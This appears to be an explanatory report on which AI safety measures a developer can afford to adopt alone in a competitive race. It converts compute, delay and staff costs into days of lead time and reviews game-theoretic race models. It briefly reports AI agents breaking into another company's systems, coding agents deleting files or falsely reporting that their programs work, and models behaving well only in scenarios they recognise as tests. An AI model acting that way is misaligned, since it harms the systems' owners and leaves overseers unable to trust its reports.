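# Which AI safety measures a developer can afford to adopt alone during a race

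## The problem of adopting safety measures alone

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to make serious harm from an AI system less likely, whether from people misusing the system or from the system acting against its makers' wishes. Nearly every such measure takes staff, computing power or weeks of waiting, or makes the product less useful. A developer with no competitors could weigh these drawbacks against the benefit and decide. But the companies that build the most capable AI systems have close competitors, and so do the countries they work in. A company that spends two months on a precaution its rivals skip may end up two months behind. Race pressure is the resulting incentive to drop or weaken a safety measure because a rival may get ahead. Its strength depends first of all on how close the rivals are.

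### The racers and the distance between them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In December 2026, the main companies competing to build them are American: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia on the American side, and describes a Chinese field of dozens of companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Some of the Chinese entrants were unexpected, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company that joined the race in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. A developer that worries about being overtaken therefore has to watch more than one rival.

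In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to make the race sound close. But outside measurements fit his range for China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks model capability on a single index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed models.

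Newer comparisons disagree about how far China trails the United States. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Two months later, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why do American models lead again?), by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reported no Chinese model in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the firm's index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had rebuilt the index in late October around harder software and research tasks, and on the old version Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported a July study by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent for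 cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models.

The gap looks small on some tests and large on long, difficult work. Developers in a race want models that can do difficult work, so the upper half of Amodei's range seems the better guess for China. But these scores don't measure time, which is what a delayed developer loses. Lead time, the number of days or months by which one developer is ahead of the next, is therefore the most useful unit for stating how far a safety measure sets a developer back.

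### Training, weights and use

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these weights, starting with pretraining, a long stage in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at each step. Later stages use practice tasks and feedback to shape the model's behaviour. Running the finished model to produce answers or do work is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights can run inference without paying for training, so a single theft can erase much of a lead that took a year to build.

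Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, often before any customer gets it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When a developer relies on a model this heavily, delaying internal deployment slows the research that produces the next model. In a race, that can harm the developer more than the sales it would lose by delaying a release.

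### The alignment tax

The standard term for the extra cost of making an AI system safe is the alignment tax, or safety tax. (An aligned system is one that tries to do what its operators want.) The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. Real cases lie between two extremes that it describes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

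Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. Developers and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, by making safe methods perform better or by finding ways to align the methods that already perform best. EA Forum's *alignment tax* divides the first response into persuading individual actors to accept the tax and helping groups coordinate so that all of them accept it. Persuasion is enough for a measure that a company will adopt by itself, but if no company will adopt a measure unless the others do, they need an agreement and somebody to check that everyone keeps it.

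Competition lowers the alignment tax that developers will voluntarily accept. When ChatGPT was new, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, won more users. As Leike noted, the products also differed in other ways, so the example is only suggestive.

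### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing, but they did not promise to slow down.

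Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures on the statement the next day, and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. These people set the pace at their own companies, so the statement is good evidence that people in the race feel pressure from it.

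Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Suppose two companies can each either slow down or race. Each would most like to race while the other slows, then for both to slow, then for both to race, and would least like to slow while the other races. Racing is therefore the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that they both slowed down.

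The reasoning depends on that ranking, which in turn depends on how much a precaution sets a company back. If a precaution takes two days and protects a company's weights from theft, the company is better off taking it whether or not its rival does, so there is no dilemma. The signatories were writing about slowing down, where the only disadvantage is lost time. Even so, two companies have slowed down without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had paused training its models after its own AI agents broke into another company's systems that July, and in November Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

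### What a measure requires of rivals

A unilateral measure is one that a developer or state adopts regardless of what its rivals do. In September, Amodei (2026) announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He urged governments to require the same of other frontier companies, but Anthropic made its promise without waiting for those companies to make the same one.

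A conditional commitment is a promise to adopt a measure only if rivals do the same, or only while one is ahead. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a version of this to the United States in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The United States should pause AI research and seek a deal with China, and if China is determined to race regardless, the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Such a promise limits what its maker can lose, but it is hard to know whether the condition holds because competitors often have to guess how far along their rivals are.

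Other measures work only when competitors share them. A cap on the speed of the whole field is the obvious example, because a company that obeys it alone slows only itself and lets its competitors get ahead. The remaining two steps of Amodei's September plan also depend on others taking part. In one, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. In the other, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, whose compliance would be hard to verify.

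Which of these groups a measure belongs to can change with the size of a company's lead. A company with a year's lead could adopt a two-month delay by itself, but with a three-week lead it could offer the delay only on condition that others followed.

### The measures in question

Interpretability tools let researchers examine the computations inside a model instead of judging it by its output alone. Misuse classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers to block help with building weapons or attacking computer networks. Interpretability takes up researchers' time, while a classifier adds a little computation to every answer and sometimes blocks a harmless request.

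Security means keeping model weights and research secrets from thieves, who range from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of large states. Strict security slows down the daily work of a company's own staff, but it also stops rivals from catching up by stealing its work.

Testing looks for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people in charge. It has the most effect under eval gating, in which a developer refuses to train, use or release a model until it has passed set tests. How far this sets the developer back in the race depends largely on whether other work can continue while the tests run.

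A waiting period is a set time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results.

Compute monitoring means recording and checking what AI chips are doing, from inside or outside a company. Large training runs need many chips, so anyone monitoring them can tell roughly what a developer is doing. Outside monitoring could also let each developer check whether the others are keeping their promises, which conditional commitments depend on.

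### The case that the conflict is small

Many people doubt that safety costs enough to decide a race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion mostly asked companies to publish their policies and test for catastrophic abilities. The essay guesses that testing would cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for training a next-generation model. It also reports that people at AI companies put the true figure nearer to 1 per cent of training costs, because of staff, complexity and delay. It allows another 1 per cent for outside audits and for chips that report their location. At 2 per cent in total, a country able to train a model ten times the size of its rival's best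 could still train one about 9.8 times the size. Some of the measures might widen the lead, since secure data centres keep spies out and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

This argument is strong for a country whose laws bind all its companies, but weaker for a company acting alone, whose nearest rival is a few months behind and has no duty to adopt the same measures. The proposals have also become more demanding since 2025. A company with money to spare can absorb a cost of 1 per cent of its training budget, but it cannot easily make up the time lost to a 90-day wait.

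Some measures also benefit the developer that adopts them, which supports the optimists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies took an interest in the practice once they heard. A developer in a race is therefore concerned with the net loss from a measure, which is what it loses by adopting the measure minus what it gains privately, for example in customers, recruits or secrets kept.

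There is a separate dispute about how much delay the existing lead allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. The two positions are compatible, because a lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough for precautions that take days or weeks but not for a delay of several years.

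Whether a developer can adopt a safety measure alone therefore depends on the measure and the developer. The developer first works out how many days of lead time the measure would take and subtracts what it would gain from the measure. It then compares this net loss with what it can bear, which depends on the size of its lead and how sure it is of that lead. Next, it checks the answer against history, because armed services have faced the same choice over nuclear weapons, submarines and military AI, and their record shows which precautions survived competition. Finally, it states whether it will keep the measure unconditionally or only under certain conditions, and who will be able to tell if it stops.

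## Working out what a measure costs

Safety measures take computing power (compute), calendar days and staff time. Some also make a model's answers slower or more expensive, or cause it to refuse harmless requests, and giving outsiders access may reveal something a rival can use. To add these up, a developer must first convert them into lead time. Compute is the easiest to convert, and several of the others can be converted into lost compute first.

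### From compute to days

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every D months, and a safety measure takes a fixed share f of it from now on. A share of 1 − f remains for everything else. To have as much to work with as it would have had without the measure, the developer needs its total compute to grow by a further factor of 1/(1 − f). The logarithm of that factor to base 2 is the number of extra doublings, so

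delay in months = D × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

If a measure takes half of a developer's compute, the developer needs one extra doubling to make up for it and so runs one doubling time late. With a doubling time of six months, taking 1 per cent of compute delays the developer by about 2.6 days, 5 per cent by about 13.5 days and 20 per cent by about 1.9 months. A developer that permanently gives up 5 per cent of its compute stays about 13.5 days behind where it would have been, and the delay doesn't grow from year to year.

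For many measures the delay is small. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 2 per cent of the training budget for testing, audits and chip tracking works out to about five days, if that share of the budget buys the same share of compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By the rule, moving all of that compute to capability research would put Anthropic about 16 days further ahead, and doubling the safety share would set it back about 17 days.

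A doubling time of six months is about right for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The economist Gan uses the same doubling time in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), citing Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in a year. Spending is only a rough guide to chips, and Gan calls this a fast case. Other measures grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, while the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter doubles every nine months.

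| Share of compute diverted | Doubling every 5.2 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 2.6 days | 4.0 days |
| 5% | 11.7 days | 13.5 days | 20.3 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 1.9 months | 2.9 months |

When growth is slower, a developer takes longer to make up the share it loses to a measure. The top companies have grown faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger part of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth could depend much more directly on how fast the world makes chips, so the last column may become the realistic one.

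### Whether research or customers give up the compute

The rule treats all compute alike, but developers divide theirs between research and serving customers. Gan starts with a company that uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Moving five percentage points from capability research to safety reduces the compute for capability research by a tenth, and the delay is 28 days instead of 13.5. If the five points come from serving customers, no new capability is delayed.

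A company in a race will therefore want to take the compute from its customers' share. But this reduces the revenue that pays for later chips, an effect that Gan's model leaves out because it fixes the growth of compute in advance. The split between research and customers varies widely between companies. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. From Anthropic's stock-market filing, Gan calculates that at most 27 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers. Taking one percentage point of total compute from research therefore removes a smaller fraction of Anthropic's research compute than of OpenAI's, and delays Anthropic by fewer days.

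The rule also fails when a measure takes up resources only temporarily. A developer that diverts a fifth of its research compute for one month gets it all back the next month, so the rule gives a delay of zero. But the developer has lost some of that month's research, and to count the loss it has to add up research over time.

### Gan's arrival-time formula

A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), does this as part of a model of racing companies. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of all compute used for research, the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

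Research has diminishing returns in this model. Its pace rises with the square root of the compute put into it, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace, and halving it still leaves 71 per cent of the pace. Compute doubles every six months, which means that research capacity doubles every twelve. Each capability level takes a fixed total of accumulated research, after allowing for the help that better models give. Adding up the research from the start gives the month T in which a company with x per cent of its compute in research reaches the end:

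2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At x = 50, the square root is 1 and T is 18. At x = 25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, and T is 22.1. Halving research adds 4.1 months, compared with six months under the simple rule. Cutting research from 50 to 45 per cent adds about 18 days, compared with 28 under the simple rule.

The gap arises because Gan counts accumulated research. A cut made today destroys no past work, so the delay starts at zero and builds. Under Gan's formula, halving research delays a milestone due in month 6 by about 2.0 months, one due in month 12 by about 3.3 months, and one due in month 18 by about 4.1 months. Over a long enough period the delay approaches six months, the simple rule's answer. Diminishing returns slow the build-up, and without them the milestone due in month 18 would be 5.4 months late. They do not explain the gap alone,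 because they soften the cut but also weaken the growth in compute that would make up for it. If the only question is when research regains a given pace, these two effects cancel and the answer is again six months.

The simple rule thus gives an upper limit on the delay a measure causes, a sensible first estimate for a developer that would rather overstate the delay than understate it. Gan's formula suits a race that will be over in a year or two, and it also handles the temporary diversion. Losing a fifth of research compute for one month slows that month's research by about 11 per cent, which puts the developer roughly three days behind. A year later, research runs twice as fast, so the lag has shrunk to about a day and a half. If the loss recurs, the lag builds towards the upper limit instead of fading.

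The square-root relationship between compute and research speed is an assumption, and the numbers are for a hypothetical scenario. In Gan's baseline, a developer near full speed loses about 0.11 months for each percentage point of compute it takes from research, but only 0.08 months if research responds more weakly to compute.

### Converting the other costs

When a measure increases the compute needed for each answer, the increase can be converted into days of delay. Suppose a filter adds 5 per cent to the computation behind every answer, and answering customers takes 45 per cent of a company's compute. The filter then uses 2.25 per cent of the company's total compute. If that comes out of a research share of 50 per cent, the simple rule gives a delay of about 12 days. If the company instead charges customers more or serves fewer of them, it loses sales.

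Wrongly refused requests and slow answers also lose sales. If a company buys chips in proportion to its revenue, losing 1 per cent of revenue eventually reduces its compute by 1 per cent, equivalent to a delay of 2.6 days. The effect would be much smaller for a company with plenty of cash and more demand than it can serve. Anthropic's demand for compute has generally exceeded its supply, so when one customer leaves, another can use the chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also notes that the company has $131 billion on hand. The 2.6-day estimate applies better to a developer with idle chips and little cash.

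Some measures make the model itself less capable. On Epoch AI's capability index, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. This conversion can mislead because, in a race, a model's ability to replace its developer's researchers matters more than its general score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an internal Anthropic model that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on a similar index, about a month of progress. He thought that estimate was too low, partly because the model did far better on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers.

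A 30-day wait sets a company back 30 days only if all work stops. If the wait holds up a third of the company's research, it sets the company back about ten days. But each day of delay now means more lost progress than it once did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a rival 30 days behind now trails by about twice as much in ability on those tasks as it would have a year earlier.

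The effect of losing staff time is harder to estimate, because there is no agreement on how much progress depends on it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that works out at around 40. If the same relationships held for small losses, taking away a tenth of researchers' time would slow progress by between 2 and 4 per cent, or 7 to 16 days over a year. The lag would grow every year until the company hired replacements. The true loss could well be larger, because all these estimates include a limit that applies only when staff speed up, which is that they soon run short of chips.

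Disclosing a secret doesn't slow the developer down, but it helps a rival catch up. The developer's lead shrinks by the time the rival would have needed to discover the same thing. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously. It let METR examine how far AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but without most of the evidence for them.

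### Net cost and alignment windfalls

These are all gross costs, and the net cost can be negative once the adopter's private gains are subtracted. An alignment windfall is a safety investment that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Leike estimated that this made up 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of GPT-3 Instruct, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. The same share of a company's compute today would be worth between 13.5 days and 1.9 months. No company would skip the training to save that time, because customers want a model that does as they ask.

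Supporters of the idea conclude that safety researchers should look for more methods that pay for themselves, because companies will adopt those without persuasion. This is good advice, but it helps least where race pressure is strongest. A company under pressure looks only a few months ahead and can choose only among methods it knows about. It will also drop a safety method once something cheaper pleases customers equally well. The commercial benefit can shrink too, because a feature that every rival has copied no longer wins customers. By then, however, all the companies bear its cost, so none falls behind.

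Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes the bolder claim that competition to release new models has itself pushed companies towards better alignment. His main evidence is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios designed to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as capabilities rose, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the scores gave his team its first metric to improve against.

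The improvement is evidence that safety and capability can advance together, but weaker evidence that competition caused it. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI faces the same competitors, so the companies' own choices must explain part of the difference. Scores also tend to improve faster than the underlying problem once developers work to raise them, and a model may behave well only in scenarios it recognises as tests. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability. Three months after he wrote, agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the companies he credits, broke into another company's systems.

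Rinehart is probably right about faults that customers run into. A coding agent that deletes files, leaks data or falsely reports that its program works costs the buyer money, and the buyer can switch to another supplier, so companies have a strong reason to fix such faults quickly. The incentive to fix flattery is mixed, because it can harm users who enjoy it.

Other safety properties protect people who never buy the product. A customer gains nothing when a model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and is worse off when the same filter blocks an innocent request, as happened to some DALL·E 2 users. Customers also can't see how a model behaves during internal deployment. The net cost of measures like these is close to the gross cost, unless the company benefits in another way, such as when security keeps its research from rivals. Investors don't obviously reward these measures either.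 In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety and treats slowing down as a matter for the whole industry. It also tells investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

### Costs that developers seldom measure

Records are poor even for compute, the easiest cost to count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate compute. But the company's own 6 per cent figure covers a single week. It also relies on what Gan calls "best-effort labels", because Anthropic plans its compute as one pool rather than by task.

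Records of staff time are worse. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* had to estimate the share of research devoted to safety by collecting the titles of companies' publications and having a language model judge which ones concerned safety. Publications are a poor substitute for hours because companies publish some kinds of work much more readily than others. Developers also don't publish how many customers leave after a model wrongly refuses a request, or how many days a rival gains from a disclosed secret.

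The most important unknown may be how much safety work also advances capability. For example, a technique for finding out why a model fails can help to make the next one stronger, in which case part of the compute diverted to safety also advances capability. In Gan's calculations, a regulator setting a fixed share of compute for safety would gain more from knowing the size of this effect than from knowing how productive the safety research is.

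## How much cost a racer can bear

Once a developer has estimated the net cost of a measure, it needs a limit to compare it with. That limit depends on the developer's lead and on how its rivals respond. A company that is 60 days ahead and uses 50 of them on precautions is still in front, unless a rival speeds up by dropping precautions of its own. How far a rival will go depends on how much it minds losing and how much it fears a disaster. Several mathematical models of races show how these factors combine, although they cannot give a particular company an exact number of days.

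### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

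A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat or try to overtake:

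- If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e. On average it gets s(1 − e).
- To overtake, it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its own AI then works with about that probability, so on average it gets s − Δ.

The second team accepts defeat if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit, capped at 1, and the same reason for it, that the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can hold safety at 0.2. To win, the second team would have to drop its safety to 0.1, and its average payoff would then be 0.1, the same as if it accepted defeat. If the leader tried 0.3 instead, the second team could win with safety at 0.2 and get 0.2 on average, more than the 0.15 it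 would get by losing. So the leader stays at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the capability gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

### Adding a price

Complete safety in this model always costs one whole unit of capability. Real measures differ a great deal in cost, so it helps to add a price k, the capability a team gives up by going from no safety to complete safety. This extension is new here and is not in the 2013 paper. The score becomes c − ks. To overtake, the second team now has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ/k, and the same comparison as before gives

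s ≤ Δ/(ke).

The leader can therefore adopt complete safety when k ≤ Δ/e. With Δ = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the limit is k = 0.2. At the original price of k = 1, this leader could reach a safety level of only 0.2, and at k = 0.4 it could reach 0.5. Dividing every score by k turns the extension into the original model with larger differences in capability, so the price adds no new assumption about how teams behave. Dividing the price by five therefore raises the safety level the leader can reach by as much as multiplying its lead by five.

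If capability grows at a steady rate, a developer's net cost of safety and its lead can both be measured in days. The developer can maintain complete safety if its total net cost is no more than the lead divided by e, the rival's enmity, which measures how much the rival minds losing. A company 60 days ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 could therefore bear a cost of 120 days. This is more than its lead, but the rival could overtake only by giving up half of its own safety, and with an enmity of 0.5 it would not think this worth the risk. If e is 1, the limit is 60 days.

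A developer should limit the total delay from its precautions by the size of its lead rather than by its rival's enmity, which nobody can observe. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger will cut its precautions without hesitation, so the leader can count on staying ahead only if its own precautions delay it by less than its lead. A company that believes it is between 30 and 90 days ahead should plan on 30. Because the limit applies to all precautions together, six measures that take ten days each use up a 60-day lead, even though each delay looks small.

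### Racers that start level

With no lead, Δ is zero and the leader can afford no safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied level racers in more detail. In its model, two players go through a series of development rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize for finishing first. A safe player pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was earning more.

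When the race is short and the final prize is large, the cost of safety, c, makes no difference, and the result depends only on speed and the chance of a setback. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so both are better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent, so safe behaviour spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes players 50 per cent faster, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the chance of a setback is between these thresholds, all players would do better if everyone were safe, but nearly all end up unsafe.

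The formula is unrealistic for precautions that slow a player only slightly. If skipping a precaution makes a player just 1 per cent faster, which for a company is about three days in a year, safe behaviour still spreads only when the chance of a setback exceeds 67 per cent. The formula gives this result because it assumes that a player who is even a moment ahead wins everything. By contrast, in simulations of a long race, where the benefits of each round add up to more than the final prize, safe players did well, including those who began safely and then copied their opponent's last move.

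### Whether better models make safety dearer

The cost of safety may also change as models improve. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows in proportion to its compute raised to the power β, and safety in proportion to its compute raised to the power α. A 1 per cent gain in performance lowers safety by θ per cent, so a higher θ means that better models are harder to make safe.

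A firm that doubles its compute for both safety and performance multiplies its safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. If θ is greater than α/β, this factor is below 1, and cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous. If α and β are both one half, the threshold for θ is 1. At θ = 1.5, a firm that doubles its compute for performance then has to multiply its compute for safety by 2.8 to stay equally safe. If it starts with one unit for safety to every ten for performance, it will need four to every ten after four doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. At θ = 0.5, the required ratio of safety to performance compute would fall.

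Jensen and colleagues assumed values for θ rather than measuring it. They note that θ could be low or even negative where buyers would reject an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars. The fall in misalignment scores over 2025 suggests that θ is low for faults customers notice. There is less reason to expect a low θ for dangers customers never see. A developer should estimate θ again for each new generation of models.

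The same model supports the idea that a lead lets a firm invest more in safety. If one firm gets compute cheaply enough, it can win the race and still afford almost any level of safety. Where θ is high, helping a weaker firm catch up reduces safety because both firms then cut corners.

### Gan's racing hurdle

Gan drops the assumption that the first company to finish takes everything. In the three-company race that underlies the arrival-time formula, a month's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize against any one rival by about 1.08, and a year's multiplies them by 2.5. A short delay therefore reduces a company's chance of winning only slightly.

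The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. At full speed the total is 139 points, which corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. At this level, a change of four points in hazard changes the probability by about one percentage point. The racing hurdle is how much the hazard must fall for a company to accept one more month of delay.

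Gan's hurdle weighs a company's private gain from moving a month faster against the danger. Receiving its reward a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to the company, and its better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But the company runs only one of three AI programmes, so slowing down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. A company will therefore delay alone only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three companies, one of them would win the prize whatever the pace, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

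A measure that takes three days causes a delay of a tenth of a month, so it has to cut the hazard by about 0.8 points. The table applies Gan's figures to longer delays. The required cut in the last row is approximate because the calculation is exact only for small changes.

| Delay taken by one company | Its chance of the prize (33.3% with no delay) | Cut in hazard needed, if all three took the delay |
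|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33.2% | 0.8 points |
| 14 days | 32.6% | 3.8 points |
| 1 month | 31.7% | 8.3 points |
| 3 months | 28.5% | 25 points |

A three-day measure must remove 0.8 of the 139 points of total hazard, or about 0.6 per cent. Many people think 75 per cent is far too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and Gan repeats the calculation with 25 per cent. The hurdle falls to 1.7 points a month, but the total hazard falls in proportion, so a three-day measure must still remove about 0.6 per cent of it. A developer can therefore use this fraction without knowing the absolute risk. A three-day test that prevents one catastrophe in a hundred would clear the hurdle, while a three-month pause would have to prevent nearly one in five.

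The hurdle was designed for slower research, so applying it to tests or filters assumes that a day lost to them harms a company's odds as much as a day lost to slower research. That seems reasonable. A bigger problem is that companies may respond to added safety by racing faster. In Gan's model, this response cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk from more productive safety research.

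The hurdle also rises with the number of racers, from 5.0 points a month for two companies to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore poor evidence that it thinks the danger is small.

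### Whether rivals follow

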